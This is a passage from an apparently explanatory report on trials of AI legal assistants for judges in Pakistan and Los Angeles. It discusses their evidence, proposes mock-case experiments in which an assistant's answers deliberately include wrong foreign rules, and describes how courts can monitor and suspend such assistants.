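| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work | 487 in March 2024, 492 in September 2024, 218 in February 2025 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Law and technology | February 2025 |
| Comparison group | 182 | No | Law and technology | February 2025 |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks. Judges practised using JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check its output against the sources. The general course did not teach the tool. The comparison group took it too, so the researchers could separate the effect of JudgeGPT from the effect of attending a course.

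Targeted training increased use. After 40 weeks, judges who took the targeted course had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, about four times as many as judges who had access but took only the general course.

Training also changed what judges asked the tool to do. Across both groups with access, open questions about the law made up 40% of an average judge's conversations, improving text 17% and drafting new text 15%. Judges with targeted training asked fewer open questions and more often had the tool improve or summarise text, as the course had advised. This probably reduced the risk of the tool introducing foreign rules, since it rarely does so when correcting grammar. The trial therefore provides less evidence about legal research, where courts with thin precedent most need help.

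The average judge handed over a substantive part of the work, such as the decision or the reasons for it, in about 18% of conversations. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

About 55% of judges in the comparison group reported using GPT or another AI system in their work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever tools judges already had, and cannot show how judges would work without AI.

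The three arms are also less alike than they appear in the table. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record the designs of their trials, 979 judges signed up in February 2024, and the researchers randomly chose which of them would take the targeted course in March and which in September. Another 580 judges signed up later, and only they could be assigned to the other two arms. The fairest comparison is therefore among those 580, who were split into groups of 218, 180 and 182.

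In that smaller comparison, targeted training raised the share of judges who called themselves frequent AI users by about 8 percentage points, compared with 13 in the full sample. The 8-point difference could be due to chance. The gap in logged use is so large that early enthusiasm probably doesn't explain all of it, but the paper doesn't report logged use for the 580 alone.

### Counting cases and appeals

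Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. They compared districts because their court statistics do not count cases by judge. For each of 118 districts, they divided the number of judges assigned to the March 2024 course by the number of sitting judges, then checked whether districts with a higher share had a larger increase in resolved cases in 2024.

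They estimate that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year if all its judges were trained. In the median district about 20% of judges were trained, which implies 1,848 more cases (9,239 × 0.20), or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200.

The volunteers who started in March were randomly selected, but judges chose whether to volunteer. A district with many keen judges would tend to have a high share and might have been speeding up anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts beforehand, which reduces this worry but does not remove it.

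The results also cover only one year after the training, and the number of cases closed in Pakistan varies widely from year to year. District courts closed 3.7 million cases in 2021, 1.8 million in 2022 and 5.0 million in 2024. The analysis removes the effect of changes that affect every district equally, but it cannot remove the effect of a local drive to clear old cases.

The size of the effect is hard to believe, because the estimate implies that a trained judge resolves about a third more cases while sending JudgeGPT about five prompts a week. The data may also contain an error. The paper's summary table lists a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, but a share cannot exceed 1. If the same numbers went into the main analysis, the 6.3% figure needs recalculating.

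Even a correct figure would not separate the effect of the tool from that of the training, because the court statistics end before the other two arms started. The paper's estimate that courts save $38.50 for each dollar spent on running JudgeGPT has the same weaknesses. It assumes that eight judges with the tool could replace ten without it, and it leaves out the cost of development and user support.

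Until November 2024, the trial's registry summary listed case disposal rates among the outcomes to be studied. The researchers then removed these rates from the summary, but later made them the paper's headline result. According to the paper, its administrative data became available only after registration. That may be so, but readers should give more weight to results that researchers committed to in advance.

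Appeals fell slightly, by an estimated 0.17 or so per 1,000 resolved cases at median exposure, from an average of 19.4. If training had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

Appeals are a weak sign of whether judges got the law right. Appeals in this trial went to other judges within the trial-court system, and High Court reversals may take years to appear. People also appeal only if they can afford to and someone notices a mistake. If a judge lets the widow stay by applying the English rule on long occupation, and the brothers' lawyer mistakes it for local law, nobody will appeal on that ground. Better-written judgments could also reduce appeals by making wrong decisions more convincing.

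### Writing quality and legal accuracy

To measure quality, the researchers had a model, GPT-5-mini, compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the trial began. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges who used JudgeGPT with targeted training, against 42% in the comparison group. These results cover 259 judges, and one of the paper's statistical checks did not rule out chance.

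Two Pakistani lawyers also rated 90 pairs of opinions without knowing which came first. Excluding ties, their ratings matched the model's choice 70.6% of the time and each other's 73.0%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The model therefore agreed with the lawyers nearly as often as they agreed with each other, though the lawyers often disagreed.

The lawyers and the model considered clarity, concision, the presentation of facts and legal reasoning. A well-organised opinion based on a foreign rule could score highly, especially if the reader did not look up its sources.

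Neither the paper nor its appendices report whether JudgeGPT's answers or the judges' opinions stated the law correctly, cited real cases or kept out foreign rules. The closest measure, the "number of legal arguments", counts references to statutes and precedents, so an invented case would increase it. The chat analysis used only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's replies.

Pakistan already has the material to fill this gap. Lawyers could take a sample of the 4,000 opinions that judges submitted and check whether the citations are real and support the points they are cited for. They could also check JudgeGPT's answers to the 377,721 prompts it had received by May 2026. If they checked 400 randomly chosen answers on points of law and found 40 wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%.

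### Checking debt claims in Los Angeles

A study for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County did measure accuracy, but on a much narrower task. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which is a ruling in its favour without a contest. The court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year from debt collectors, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

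In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a request for default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

One assistant checks each file against seven legal requirements. It extracts quotations and tables from the file, and a program confirms that each one appears there. The assistant then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links its reasons to the pages.

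The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant, spending up to ten minutes on each. The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%. The table shows five of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Right without assistant | Right with assistant | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
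|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Who has owned the debt since the write-off | 88% | 93% | 44%, could be chance | 18%, could be chance |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 5%, could be chance | 24% |

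The students rejected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but followed some on points that students working alone had got right. Six of the reviews involved a gap in the debt's ownership history, and each group caught the gap in only three. Worledge and colleagues found the largest gains where someone had to search many pages for a particular fact.

This is much easier than answering the question in the widow's case. The reviewers knew the seven requirements in advance, and the evidence had to be in a file of about 55 pages. Once the assistant pointed to a payment date, a student could check it in seconds. The judge in the widow's case doesn't have a list of everything that matters. The deciding judgment may also be missing from the collection, and opening every link would not reveal that it was missing.

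A court with thin precedent could still start with this kind of work. An assistant could check whether the brothers served their claim on the widow, filed it on time and attached the required documents. The Los Angeles results suggest that an assistant might help, though they come from law students who worked for a few hours and had up to two and a half times the usual time per case. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the court itself.

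### A trial of independence

Neither study shows whether judges keep thinking for themselves when an assistant gives them a wrong rule of law. A court could test this with mock cases. One group of judges would read the file and write a provisional view before seeing the assistant's answer, and the other would see the answer first. Some answers would deliberately include a foreign rule. Earlier experiments on the timing of advice asked members of the public to judge guilt, so their results may not apply to judges deciding questions of law.

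Each case with a planted rule needs a settled local answer, so that nobody can dispute that the rule is wrong. The widow's case would not work, because experts disagree about section 12. A better one would be a dispute over a will made before a marriage, in a country where marriage does not cancel a will. The planted answer would state the English rule that marriage cancels an earlier will, in plain local-sounding language and without an English citation. The trial should use several foreign rules, since judges may know one of them well.

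Lawyers who do not know which group a judge was in would read the final reasons and record whether the judge applied the planted rule. Suppose there are 100 judges in each group. Among those who saw the assistant first, 40 adopt the error. Among those who wrote a view first, 25 do. The difference is 15 percentage points, and its 95% interval is:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100)

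This gives a range of about 2 to 28 points. Writing a view first probably helps, but the benefit could be tiny or very large. If the true rates were 40% and 25%, a trial of this size would have only about a 63% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 150 judges per group.

Many countries do not have 300 trial judges. A smaller judiciary could run the trial jointly with neighbouring countries, or have each judge decide several cases, half of them in each order. In the second design, the analysis has to account for likely similarities between answers from the same judge.

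The trial also needs cases in which the assistant is right. Suppose that in those cases, 85 of the 100 judges who see the assistant's answer first reach the right result, compared with 80 of the 100 who write their own view first. Writing first then prevents 15 errors per 100 cases when the assistant is wrong, but causes 5 per 100 when it is right. On these figures, writing first reduces total errors only if the assistant is wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

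Even with a more accurate assistant, a court might prefer the provisional view, because a mistake shared by many judges is harder to notice than a mistake made by one.

A third group with no assistant would show how many judges apply the English rule from their own legal training. If 10 of 100 do, the assistant did not cause all 40 errors in the group that saw that rule first. Adding one unsettled case would show whether the assistant narrows the range of opinion. If judges working alone split 60 to 40 on that case and judges with the assistant split 90 to 10, the assistant has probably moved them towards one reading.

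### Consent and mock cases

Researchers should never plant an error in a real case, because someone could lose their home as a result. Even if the judge has agreed to take part in the study, the litigants have not. The JudgeGPT researchers planted no errors, obtained the judges' consent and had approval from two ethics bodies. Their ethics appendix still lists lower-quality decisions as a risk to litigants, and they addressed this risk by measuring decision quality and appeals afterwards.

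Before a mock trial, researchers should tell judges that some of the assistant's answers may be wrong, but not which ones or how many. After the trial, on the same day, they should show each judge the planted rules and the correct local sources. Otherwise a judge might apply the English rule on wills in a real hearing the next week.

Judges must be free to decline to take part, which is harder to ensure when the invitation comes from the body that trains them or decides their promotions. The research team should not share individual results with court leaders or ministries, and should publish only group figures. An ethics committee from outside the court should approve the plan, and the researchers should register the main outcome they will measure before the first judge takes part.

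Mock cases also have limits. Some judges will check more carefully because they know researchers are watching, and others less carefully because no real person will lose. Files prepared for a study are also shorter and tidier than real ones. A court can next try the assistant in real work, provided it has passed the court's local test. For example, the court could randomly choose which courtrooms get the assistant first, and have lawyers check the law in a sample of judgments from courtrooms with and without it.

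### Monitoring everyday use

Judges' habits change after the first few months, so a good result in a trial may not last. JudgeGPT had 692 active users in March 2025 but only 234 in May 2026, out of about 1,500 accounts. The paper does not explain the decline. A court that sees a similar decline should ask whether judges have stopped using AI or moved to a public chatbot that nobody monitors.

Lawyers can check a random sample of the assistant's answers every quarter. If they find errors in 18 of 300, the observed rate is 6% and the true rate probably lies between 4% and 9%. Checking 300 answers at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. The lawyers should see the conversations without the judges' names. New York's court system keeps the prompts of judges and court staff as official records that are open to audit and disclosure. This policy could push judges towards private chatbots.

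For perhaps ten questions a quarter, a researcher should redo the research without the assistant, searching other databases and asking the registry, because reading an answer will not reveal the authorities it missed. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate of missed authorities, but each missed case gives developers something to fix.

The software can record whether a judge opened the sources behind an answer. If judges open only 5% of them, most judges are probably trusting the footnotes without checking them. The figure is only a rough guide, since a judge may know the section by heart or have the act on paper. It should never become a personal target, because judges would click on links without reading them.

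Judges also need an easy way to report a wrong answer. The number of reports is of little use until the court compares it with the sample. Suppose the assistant gives 2,000 answers in a quarter and the sample suggests that 6%, or about 120, are wrong. If judges reported 12, that is about one error in ten. A few interviews would help show whether they noticed others but didn't report them. Williams similarly points out that when reviewers accept nearly everything, the tool may be reliable or the reviewers may be lenient.

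To find out whether judges' reasoning is becoming more alike, the court can compare judgments on the same question from before and after judges began using the assistant. Suppose 20% of family land judgments used to cite a particular case and 60% now do. A recent Supreme Court ruling might explain the change, or the assistant may have found a good case that judges used to miss. Lawyers should read some of the judgments and compare them with those of judges who rarely use the assistant. If the assistant seems to be the cause, the next judge to hear the question should invite both sides to argue whether the case should carry so much weight.

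### When to suspend the assistant

The court should decide in advance what would make it switch the assistant off, because that decision is harder once hundreds of judges depend on it.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A signed judgment relies on an invented case or a foreign rule that came from the assistant | Suspend answers on that subject until developers find the cause |
| The observed error rate on a subject is above the court's limit for two quarters in a row | Suspend that subject until the assistant passes the local test again |
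| The vendor changed the model without notice | Suspend the whole assistant until the court has retested it |
| Parliament amended an important act and the collection still has the old text | Suspend answers on that act and link to the new text |
| Someone outside the court gained access to drafts or conversations | Suspend the whole assistant and tell the people affected |

Waiting for two quarters avoids suspending a good assistant because of one unlucky sample. Suppose the limit is 5% and lawyers check 300 answers on the subject each quarter. An assistant with a true error rate of 4% has about a 2% chance of exceeding the limit twice in a row, while one with a true rate of 8% has a chance of more than 90%. For subjects in which a mistake could make someone lose their home or freedom, the court may suspend the assistant after one quarter over the limit.

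A named judge should have the power to suspend the assistant without the vendor's agreement. Keyword search of the collection should stay available during a suspension, so that judges do not turn to public chatbots.

If the assistant has given judges a wrong rule, the court should use its logs to find every judge who received it and ask them to check their pending cases. Switching off the assistant does not correct the decisions it has already influenced. If the rule affected a judgment already given, the court should tell both parties, and the judiciary may need to extend the time for an appeal.
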